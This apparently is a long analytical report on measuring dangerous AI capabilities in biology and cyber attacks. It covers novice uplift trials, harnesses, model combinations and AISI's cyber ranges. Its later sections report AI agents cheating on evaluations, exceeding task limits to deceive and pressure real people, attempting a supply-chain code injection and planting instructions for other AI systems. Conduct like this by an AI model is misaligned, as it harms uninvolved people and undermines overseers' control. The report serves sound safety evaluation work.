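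Biology is different for now, because a beginner without access to an automated laboratory still has to do the bench work. Better advice could still help a lot. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and give better answers to badly worded questions. If everyone in the AI group who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. This calculation is optimistic, and those people would still have had to pass the other two core tasks, but it makes the forecasters' 7% for a repeat with 2026 models look rather low.

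Active Site intends to repeat its trial. Until then, most of the evidence about newer models in the laboratory comes from component tests, some of which have moved closer to real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because older benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be tidier than what scientists see day to day.

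Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, tested how well AI agents decide what to try next, which the Active Site novices had to do constantly. Their company, Gamow Labs, took 20 decisions from laboratory records and gave the agents only the evidence available at the time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Hints had a similar effect in the hacking tests, where systems could exploit flaws that they failed to find on their own. The marking criteria come from what each laboratory decided, so an agent that chose an equally good alternative could lose marks.

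Working scientists seem to have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

### Other people and other conditions

Even with current models, we would learn little about experts from a trial of novices. Experts have less to learn, so AI may add less for them, as it did for RAND's technical participants on the easiest chain. But it may also add more, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues suggest may be why trained researchers have worked well with AI in other studies. Both could be true for different tasks, with AI adding little to work that experts already do routinely and a lot to work at the edge of their competence.

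Risk also depends on more than the size of the improvement. Raising an expert team's chance of success from 40% to 60% would probably be more alarming than raising a novice's from 2% to 6%, even though the proportional gain is smaller. Righetti considers trials with experts essential but much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established task, and the research could be dangerous.

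Critics can also point to the laboratory trial's artificial conditions. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help, even on a forum. A real attacker might take a year and find a partner. But the participants also had free equipment and materials, and no fear of arrest. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more, and Righetti says such trials could overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

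### Regular trials as a check on benchmarks

Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, to check whether benchmark scores still support the conclusions people draw from them. Developers would keep using benchmarks for each new model between trials. He doesn't propose a trial before every release. Companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

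The benchmarks were mainly useful while models scored below experts, because a low score was a reason to think that a model could not help much. Once models passed the experts, their scores no longer showed whether they could help much, so researchers needed studies of people doing the work.

Finding people who can run a trial like Active Site's is harder than funding it. Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, but a team of four spent more than a year on it. He also says that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Giving them access to another model is easy, but comparing two models properly would require enough people using each.

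Righetti's proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release if a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than its scores suggested. They can do this with a closed model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a trial six months later would come too late. Righetti accepts that his plan doesn't cover open-weight releases, or cases where even a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. He also wants companies to build stronger safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since safeguards take months to develop.

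Future trials would also have to be larger or measure something else. If AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would, by the usual formula, need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than three times as many as Active Site had. A smaller trial could instead track individual tasks and the steps within them, where more people succeed and differences are easier to see. Active Site found these finer measures more sensitive but warns that they are less direct evidence about the whole job, the same trade-off testers face with benchmarks.

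## When does combining models and tools add capability that no part shows?

In the studies of novices, adding a person to the system often made it perform worse than the model alone. Developers and attackers can also add software, tools, more attempts and more models. A test that scores only one bare model's first answer can't measure what any of these contribute.

A better harness helps a model use skills it already has, while a tool gives it information or actions that it lacks. Repeated attempts can turn an occasional success into a dependable one if there is a way to check which attempt worked. Several models together may solve problems that the best of them would miss alone. Most of the good evidence comes from harmless work such as repairing software, analysing companies and solving puzzles. The gains range from very large to negative, and some gains that people attribute to clever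 assembly come from extra computing.

### What a harness adds

Many harnesses shorten the record of earlier steps when it grows too long. Without this, a model that has the skills for a long task can still fail because it loses track of its work or its answer breaks off halfway. Short questions rarely expose these problems, so they don't show how much a better harness would help.

Published comparisons often report large effects from changing the harness. In an example from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a difficult set of software tasks with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a study of five models in three harnesses in which one model's score on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, varied by up to 28 points. It also describes a study in which changing the harness reversed the ranking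 of the models.

But Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, note that almost all such comparisons run each pairing of model and harness only once, although ten runs of one unchanged system can differ by up to 6 points. They ran seven models in three popular harnesses on real software faults, then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning an unchanged system, while switching model changed 26%. On a set of 445 tasks, the most elaborate harness and the simplest differed by only 0.2 points, averaged over four models.

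Liu and Han did find some real effects, but in opposite directions. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two with one Qwen model, but 14 points higher than one of them with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. The Qwen result is probably because OpenCode ended the attempt when the model's answer reached the length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode lost 33 attempts this way.

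The harness had a more obvious effect on cost. With some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with another it cost three to four times as much. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment banking work, similarly found modest differences in quality and large ones in running time. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, the better harness also depended on the model.

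Liu and Han compared three mature products, so their results don't show that a model doesn't need a good harness. They cite one harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Weaker models may also depend more on the software around them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, reports that GPT-4o's results on software repair ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. A tester who already has a good general harness will probably gain little by switching to another, unless the records show the model failing repeatedly for a reason that software could fix.

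### Harnesses built for hacking

A harness designed for one kind of work can have a much larger effect than the choice between general ones. *AgentCyberRange* can't measure that effect because it tested each model in only one harness. In *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one important machine or piece of data in 3 of 40 simulated networks with the best existing software, and in 37 with an added software layer. The layer also mattered more than the size of the model.

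The researchers built both the layer and the networks, which may have favoured their system, but chance can't explain such a large difference. Newer models may need less help. The systems in Sperisen and colleagues' 2026 study completed RAND's three attack chains with a general coding harness and simple instructions.

Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that sells defence and security technology, makes the broadest claim. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates" the risk. The firm set 18 models against a defended network without giving them a menu of tools or any supporting software. It scored each model on how far it got and on how well it found flaws in software, then averaged the two scores. Claude Mythos came first with 80. The firm then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and reports that it "rivaled" Mythos. According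 to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, this was Claude Sonnet 5, which had come 15th with a score of 13.

That would be a remarkable gain, but Booz Allen doesn't report Sonnet's score with the harness, the number of attempts or Mythos's result with the same harness. It also found that a model may refuse an attack in one configuration and carry it out in another. Sonnet's low score could therefore partly reflect refusals, and the harness may have reduced those more than it improved the model's skill. The firm says its results "strongly suggest" that fully capable combinations of model and harness already exist, but it hasn't tested open-weight or Chinese models with optimised harnesses.

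Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. On the day it published the report, it introduced Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting attacks by autonomous AI (Booz Allen, 2026). By late October, its public ranking, the *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), had grown to 30 models, but the firm still tested them without the supporting software that the firm calls decisive in its report. The claim is plausible, but *Incalmo* provides much better evidence for it than Booz Allen does.

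### What tools add

A model can use a search tool to find something published that morning and a code-execution tool to check whether its own code works, but a test of the model without tools measures neither ability.

Liu and Han gave models access to the web in early runs. In 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the model fetched the published fix for the fault it was supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the web. That was right for measuring repair skill, but it is less clearly right for testing danger, because attackers can look things up too. A system that finds an answer may do as much harm as one that works it out, at least against targets for which a published answer exists.

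More tools don't always help, though. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hardest tasks changed by no more than one task, presumably because the model could do the same work with the remaining tools. Counting a system's tools is therefore a poor way to estimate its capability. A tool adds most when it lets the system get information or take actions that it otherwise couldn't.

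### Repeated attempts and a way to check them

Retries can make an unreliable system dependable, but only if the system can tell which attempt worked. A test that grades a single answer doesn't measure that ability.

Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes an experiment on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. Models wrote each rule as a program, and software ran it on the examples and counted how many it got right. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 23% of 120 puzzles through repeated independent attempts. It solved 27.5% with a search method that used these counts to decide whether to improve an earlier program or start again. Both approaches used up to 250 model calls per puzzle, so the gain came from using the attempts better. *Wider or Deeper?*, the research paper on this method, found that it also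 beat repeated independent attempts on complex coding and engineering tasks.

These scores count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was right, but in practice the system has to choose which answer to give. Sakana AI's best combination, which also used two other models, found a correct answer to more than 30% of the puzzles. When a simple rule picked two final answers, the score fell to 19.2%, so the system lost more than a third of its successes at this step. Its checker was imperfect because a program can fit all the examples and still contain the wrong rule.

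Attackers on a network can often tell right away whether an attempt succeeded, since a password either works or doesn't. In a laboratory, finding out whether an experiment worked may take days, and each attempt uses up materials. Repeated attempts should therefore help more with hacking than with laboratory work, although failed attempts on a real network may alert its defenders.

### What a second model adds

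Two models with the same score may solve the same questions or different ones. *SLM-MUX* (2025) combined GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and the system used the majority answer from whichever model was more consistent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the models scored 50.7% and 51.1% separately and 60.1% together. On a set of mathematics problems, the pair scored 92.8%, hardly better than the 92.1% Gemini scored alone.

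The two results differ because GPT-4o could correct a far larger share of Gemini's mistakes in science than in mathematics. It solved about 46% of the science questions that Gemini missed, nearly as large a share as it solved overall. In mathematics it solved 73% of all the problems but only about 27% of those that Gemini missed. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams of models selected for making different errors, as well as for individual quality, beat teams selected for quality alone.

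Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimate the most that combining models could gain. They tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated the score of a perfect router, which sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. They report that it would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model, or 82% fewer if it could also run the models several times and pick out a correct answer.

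The 54% is an average of the percentage reductions on the 16 benchmarks, some of which had very few errors left. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, a reduction of about 36%. No real router can always pick the best model in advance, and the 82% also requires a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing. Most of the team work for Martian, a company that routes requests between models.

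*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) makes a similar calculation for three models on 615 business questions. Taking the best of the three answers to each question would raise the score from 88.4% to 92.8%. On 7% of the questions all three models did badly, so choosing between them would help little there.

The table compares these results and shows whether the single model had as much computing as the combination.

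| Combination | Task | Single model | Combination | Was the budget equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, guided search (Sakana AI) | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 27.5% | over 30% | Equal number of calls |
| GPT-4o and Gemini (*SLM-MUX*) | Science questions | 51.1% | 60.1% | The pair used ten answers per question |
| GPT-4o and Gemini (*SLM-MUX*) | Mathematics | 92.1% | 92.8% | The pair used ten answers per question |
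| Perfect choice among 21 models (Fowler and colleagues) | Average of 16 benchmarks | 82.4% | 88.8% | One model per question, but choosing is free |
| Best of three answers (business benchmark) | Business questions | 88.4% | 92.8% | No, three answers against one |

Only Sakana AI and *SLM-MUX* built a system that had to work without knowing the right answers, and Sakana AI's score doesn't cover choosing the final answer. Sakana AI also saw models build on each other's work. No single model solved one of the puzzles, so even a perfect choice among their separate answers would have failed. When the models worked together, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program, and the other two used it as a starting point to reach the right answer.

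Sakana AI now sells *Sakana Fugu*, a system that divides work among a pool of models. In the company's own tests, the Ultra version came first or joint first on five of eight benchmarks, although its pool didn't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. One of the five is the company's own benchmark.

Fugu Ultra's advantage over single models varies a great deal in Sakana AI's examples. Its lead in improving the training of a small language model was smaller than the stated uncertainty in its result. It scored 0.80 at working out the reading order of a Japanese letter from 1610, while the best of three single models scored 0.24. Fugu Ultra costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, but those prices don't show how many tokens a task requires.

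A version for security work scored 86.9% on a hacking benchmark, a score Sakana AI considers comparable to Claude Mythos Preview's. If so, limiting access to the strongest model doesn't fully limit access to its capabilities. But the benchmark is a component test, so the score doesn't show that the system could take over a whole network as Mythos Preview did.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that combinations of individually safe models enabled misuse at much higher rates than either model alone.

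### When teams of agents help

Developers can also divide a task among several copies of one model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 setups, using nine models and six kinds of work. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately, and a final step joined their results without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator assigned jobs and checked the results. In the third, the agents discussed the task as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with discussion.

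The table gives the change in average score compared with a single agent that had the same tools and the same limit on total reasoning rounds.

| Work | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a game | −39% | −70% |

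These are relative changes. In financial analysis, a single agent averaged 34.9% and a team with a coordinator averaged 63.1%. The team's agents could research different aspects of a company at the same time, while the single agent had to look at one source after another and didn't search widely enough.

In the planning game, where players make objects from raw materials, a single agent averaged 56.8% and the best kind of team averaged 34.6%. One agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the object. A team gave the recipe to one agent and told another to check the materials, which every agent could already see. The team used up its budget on messages, though the job hardly needed any.

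Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents usually stopped helping once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of tasks. The office tasks were an exception, since a single agent scored 62.9% and one kind of team still did slightly better. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases held back for testing. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per setup, so small differences may be due to chance.

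Teams of agents also need a way to check their work. Without a comparison of the agents' results, errors spread through their working records and multiplied by an estimated factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a coordinator. Most of these extra errors wasted effort without making tasks fail, since the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Larger teams of agents use more tokens to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), agents built web applications together. Adding agents reduced the tokens each one used until the team had about eight members. After that, tokens per agent rose again while the total kept growing. This result measures only token use, so it doesn't show that eight agents build the best applications.

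### Extra computing or a badly tested model

Sceptics suspect that many gains from combining components would disappear if a single model had the same amount of computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this on questions that require linking several facts, giving a single model and five kinds of multi-agent team the same number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single model averaged 39% and the teams between 31% and 38%. The single model was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

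Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything available to a single model, and M the messages that members of a team pass to each other. If the team produces its messages from C alone, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, so a single model that used all of C perfectly would make no more errors than the team. Real models overlook things in long texts, so a team that filters the text well may make fewer errors than a single model. The argument also doesn't cover agents that bring in new information by searching the web or running code, as they do in most long tasks.

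Extra computing could explain part of several other gains. *SLM-MUX* used ten answers per question, so its improvement may come from voting as well as from the second model. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning rounds rather than tokens and report coordination overheads of 58% to 515%. Extra computing may therefore explain some of their gains in financial analysis, but planning performance fell despite it.

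Other gains remain when budgets are equal. Sakana AI's guided search beat plain repetition with the same number of calls. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compared five small models answering twice each with one model answering ten times. Disagreement among the five revealed unreliable answers better, and more samples from the single model didn't close the gap. A model can repeat the same mistake, so asking it again won't always expose the error.

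Many claimed gains from harnesses are probably better explained by poor testing of the single model. Without repeated runs, a tester can't tell a gain of a few points from luck. Liu and Han calculate that even with 45 tasks per harness, a comparison would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time. Luck also inflates results that are calculated by taking the best of several models' scores. Fowler and colleagues found that this could overstate accuracy by up to 8.7% before they corrected for it, so the 4.5-point gain on the business questions may be somewhat too high.

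How testers can find a gain in capability depends on its source. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each doubling of computing added roughly the same amount of progress on its ranges, with no plateau observed. Testers can find gains of this kind by giving one model more tokens, as long as they lift limits such as the token cap on AISI's narrow suite. If a gain requires a particular combination of models and tools, they have to build that combination. Twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, even before testers choose a harness or tools, so they need some idea of which combinations to try.

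### Where assembly adds most

Combining models adds the most capability when their skills are complementary. Component tests can help find such combinations, but only if testers keep the results for each task and not just the average. A model that scores ten points below the leader may still be valuable if it solves the tasks that the leader fails. The potential gain is also larger when the best model still fails often, as it did on the science questions that GPT-4o and Gemini answered.

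Combining models and tools also adds more capability when the system can check intermediate results. It can then discard a bad step before building on it, and use its remaining attempts where they might help. If the check is unreliable, extra attempts may just produce more wrong answers to choose from. A different model can help here even if it isn't better at the task, because it may not make the same mistakes as the first.

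Finally, a team needs work it can divide. Sakana AI, quoted in The Decoder, says combining models matters most for messy, long-running tasks, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that length isn't enough. If each step depends on the one before, additional agents have little to do except exchange messages. Agents can research many aspects of a company at the same time, but making an object in the planning game involves hardly any steps they can do in parallel.

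An attack on a network partly meets these conditions. Agents can examine many machines at once, and the network's responses often show immediately whether a step worked. But an attacker moves from one machine to the next in sequence, and for that a larger team of agents may help less than a harness that keeps one agent on track. In biology, hands-on laboratory work is slow to check and hard to repeat, so combining models and tools should help more with planning. Several models could check a design on a computer before laboratory work began. This might have helped the AI users in the Active Site trial, about half of whom chose DNA pieces or a joining method that could not work.

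## How well does a simulated attack stand for a real one?

Nearly all the evidence about complete attacks comes from cyber ranges, whose builders decide which machines to include, what weaknesses those machines have and whether anyone responds to an intruder. Critics of end-to-end tests can therefore argue that a range may be longer than a puzzle but just as artificial, which is the same complaint that supporters of these tests make about puzzles.

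AISI started building cyber ranges partly because public hacking puzzles lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Its ranges are custom networks with a mix of operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive software.

AISI's early ranges only partly solved the problem. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company where nobody responds to the attack, and AISI planted a route through it. The planted route ensures that the range has a solution and lets testers count how many steps each model completes. But it also means that a model searching for a weakness always has one to find, whereas an intruder at a company with competent security staff might not. Liu and colleagues criticised the same "presumption of guilt" in puzzles.

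### A range with no planted route

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range designed to answer this objection. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network with no intentional way in, planned around likely threats and put through a security design review.

Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the architecture. The network separates office, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the machines run protective software. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started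 with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to take control of the research systems and gave them no other guidance.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's cyber range took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. This is the run in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The median run took nearly three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the cap on AISI's narrow tasks. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months that AISI spent building the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares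 passing a test with building one, and doesn't tell us how long human attackers would need.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network. Allowing for luck, its true success rate is probably above 74%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network. Another hundred runs on it would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show how often the model would beat a different, equally well-run company. To measure that, testers need more ranges, and the ranges need to be more varied than the chains Jiang and colleagues built automatically.

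The way the models solved the range is also evidence against the objection that it is artificial. AISI reports that they found attack paths it had not planted. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier ranges. This makes it much harder to dismiss Zero Energy than The Last Ones as merely a test of whether a model can recognise the sort of weakness that range designers like to plant.

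Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra probably don't contradict this result, because Irregular and AISI seem to mean different things by "hardened". Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network. In Irregular's hardest challenges the model attacked real products, whereas AISI had it attack a whole network, which can be weak in the way its parts connect even if each part is secure. If so, the model's failures against individual products would have been a poor guide to whether it could take over a company that uses them.

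### What Zero Energy left out

Zero Energy still differs from a real company in many ways, and AISI spends much of its technical report on these differences. The table lists the main ones and how each probably affected the models' chances, though these effects are inferred rather than measured.

| Condition in the test | Probable effect on the models' chances |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | Better than for someone using the public version |
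| No security team watched or responded | Better |
| A set-up mistake gave the models internal access at the start | Better |
| Some built-in Windows protections were off, because they ran poorly in the simulation | Better |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Better than against a fully updated network |
| The models only had to take control, not steal or destroy anything | Better |
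| No real employees worked there | Worse, since there was nobody to deceive |
| The models had no internet access or human help | Worse |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or leftover old systems | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search |

The disabled safeguards matter most when judging what members of the public could do with the model. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security requests and extra vetting for people who want broader access. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to get a model to help despite its safeguards), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

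Nobody can calculate the chance of a successful attack with the public version from that refusal rate. A long attack involves many requests, any of which the model might refuse, but an attacker can reword a refused request. OpenAI can also apply stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Turning off the safeguards is still the right choice for measuring capability, because safeguards sometimes fail and testers need to know what the model can do without them.

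For a company judging the danger it faces, the simulation's biggest omission is probably a security team. Zero Energy's protective software worked automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts or shut the intruder out, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage in a live network. Irregular's component tests give some reason to doubt that they could, since GPT-6 Astra avoided detection in only about half of its attempts.

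An attacker's speed matters much more when defenders are watching. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the intruder in each hour of an attack. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would then escape notice about 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours only about 11% of the time. In a range without defenders, the two models behind these attacks both score 100%. The 5% is invented, and a faster attack may also be easier to notice, but the example shows how two models with identical scores could pose very different dangers to a company with a good security team.

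Future ranges could include AI defenders, though it isn't obvious how capable those defenders should be. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the argument of the NCSC's Dave Chismon that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If Chismon is right, a range whose AI defender could act without restriction would make attacks look harder than they really are.

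The set-up mistake affects which part of an attack the result covers. It gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively began like an intruder who already had a foothold but no login details. This matters little for a threat model in which the attacker buys access, but it matters a lot to a company that wants to know whether its outer defences would hold. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from what follows, with one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

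The mistake is also realistic in one way, because real administrators misconfigure their networks too. In a range without a planted route, any weakness is one that the designers overlooked. AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC put more care into this network than most small companies could, and they still left an unintended opening.

### Why AISI calls the result a floor

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A success shows that a model can do at least this much under the test's conditions, and AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. Both Astra models won every completed run, so the range can't show how much harder a network would have to be to stop them.

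A failure supports a much weaker conclusion than a success does. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but AISI notes that it might have with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

However, the floor applies to the model's capability in the range, not to its success rate against real companies. A model that succeeds every time against an unattended network could fail most of the time against a company whose staff respond quickly. That is consistent with AISI's claim, because the model would still have the skills it showed in the range, though they might not be enough against a defender. The result supports OpenAI's decision to rate the model as Critical for cybersecurity, but that rating is a measure of what the model can do, not a forecast of how many companies it would break into.

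Zero Energy also reached saturation the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when the results came out. A success rate of 100% can't distinguish between the two Astra models, but time and cost still can, because GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of its predecessor's time and about two fifths of the cost. AISI also says it can't measure precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. Saturation is one of the main weaknesses of puzzles, and realistic tests share it. Replacing a range that took five months to build is also slower than writing a few harder puzzles.

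### Shortcuts in a realistic test

AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a realistic setting does not stop models from taking shortcuts. It does make shortcuts harder to judge. A model that solves a puzzle by finding the hidden string without exploiting the weakness has plainly avoided the task. In a simulated attack, a similar shortcut may be legitimate, because a real intruder has no intended route and would use a password that someone had left exposed.

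A simulated attack is more useful for predicting real ones if the opening the model used could also exist outside the test. If a model succeeds by reading a file that belongs to the marking software, the result provides little evidence about attacks on companies, which have no such file. Success through a carelessly exposed password may fairly represent what the model would do to a real target. Cases like RAND's, where one model benefited from what another had left behind on the target, are the hardest to judge. Real intruders sometimes find traces of earlier break-ins, but the tester wanted to find out what the second model could do alone.

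Zero Energy avoids part of this problem because it has no official solution, so a tester can't disqualify an attack just for being unexpected. The tester has to read the record and decide whether the attack exploited a flaw in the simulated company or in the equipment used to simulate it. People could reasonably disagree about the misconfigured network.

An agent taking a shortcut can also act outside the simulation. In July 2026, some agents AISI was testing tried to complete their task by acting against people who had nothing to do with it.

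### When a test reaches real people

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine experiment comparing an existing range with a new one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs in total. It gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and turned off the filters that developers use to block misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering what was happening.

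A review of the records found 19 actions in 10 runs that went beyond what the test allowed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These proportions are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere, partly because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. None of the agents broke out of its sandbox (the barrier separating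 the test from AISI's other systems). They didn't need to, because AISI had left internet access open.

AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and the agents kept looking for ways to finish it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led an agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because it assumed their training made this unnecessary. It also had no system designed to monitor the runs in real time.

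The incident raises concerns about measurement as well as safety. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Readers usually assume that a success rate such as 3 out of 10 comes from separate attempts. If one attempt can help the next, a tester may count a single discovery several times and overstate the model's reliability.

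AISI doesn't know when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed everything was part of a fictional exercise. This limits what anyone can infer about how a model would behave outside a test. An agent might be less restrained in a simulation because it thinks nobody can get hurt, in which case tests on a range would overstate its willingness to attack. But an agent that can't tell a simulation from the real internet is dangerous to test with an open connection.

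Martin, a journalist at The Record, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding writes that OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as better at respecting the limits of a task, but independent tests still found that it exceeded them. Gooding wrote for Socket, a software security company with an interest in the subject.

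### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened control over internet access, which staff now have to justify for each evaluation. It introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. It also reviewed its evaluation designs, assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and added checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

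These changes make the tests safer, but some also make them less realistic. In November, the models attacked Zero Energy without internet access, so unlike a real attacker, they could not look up a published flaw, download a tool or deceive anyone outside the network. AISI hopes that finer controls, such as letting an agent reach only some sites, will preserve most of the realism. Testers could also place fictional employees and websites inside the range, as Irregular does with simulated staff, but they would then have to show that deceiving a simulated person is about as hard as deceiving a real one.

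The pause also meant that for about two months, one of the few government bodies able to run such tests could not run its riskiest ones. Component tests seldom need an open internet connection, which is another practical reason to use them as the strongest models become more persistent.

### Flaws in real government systems

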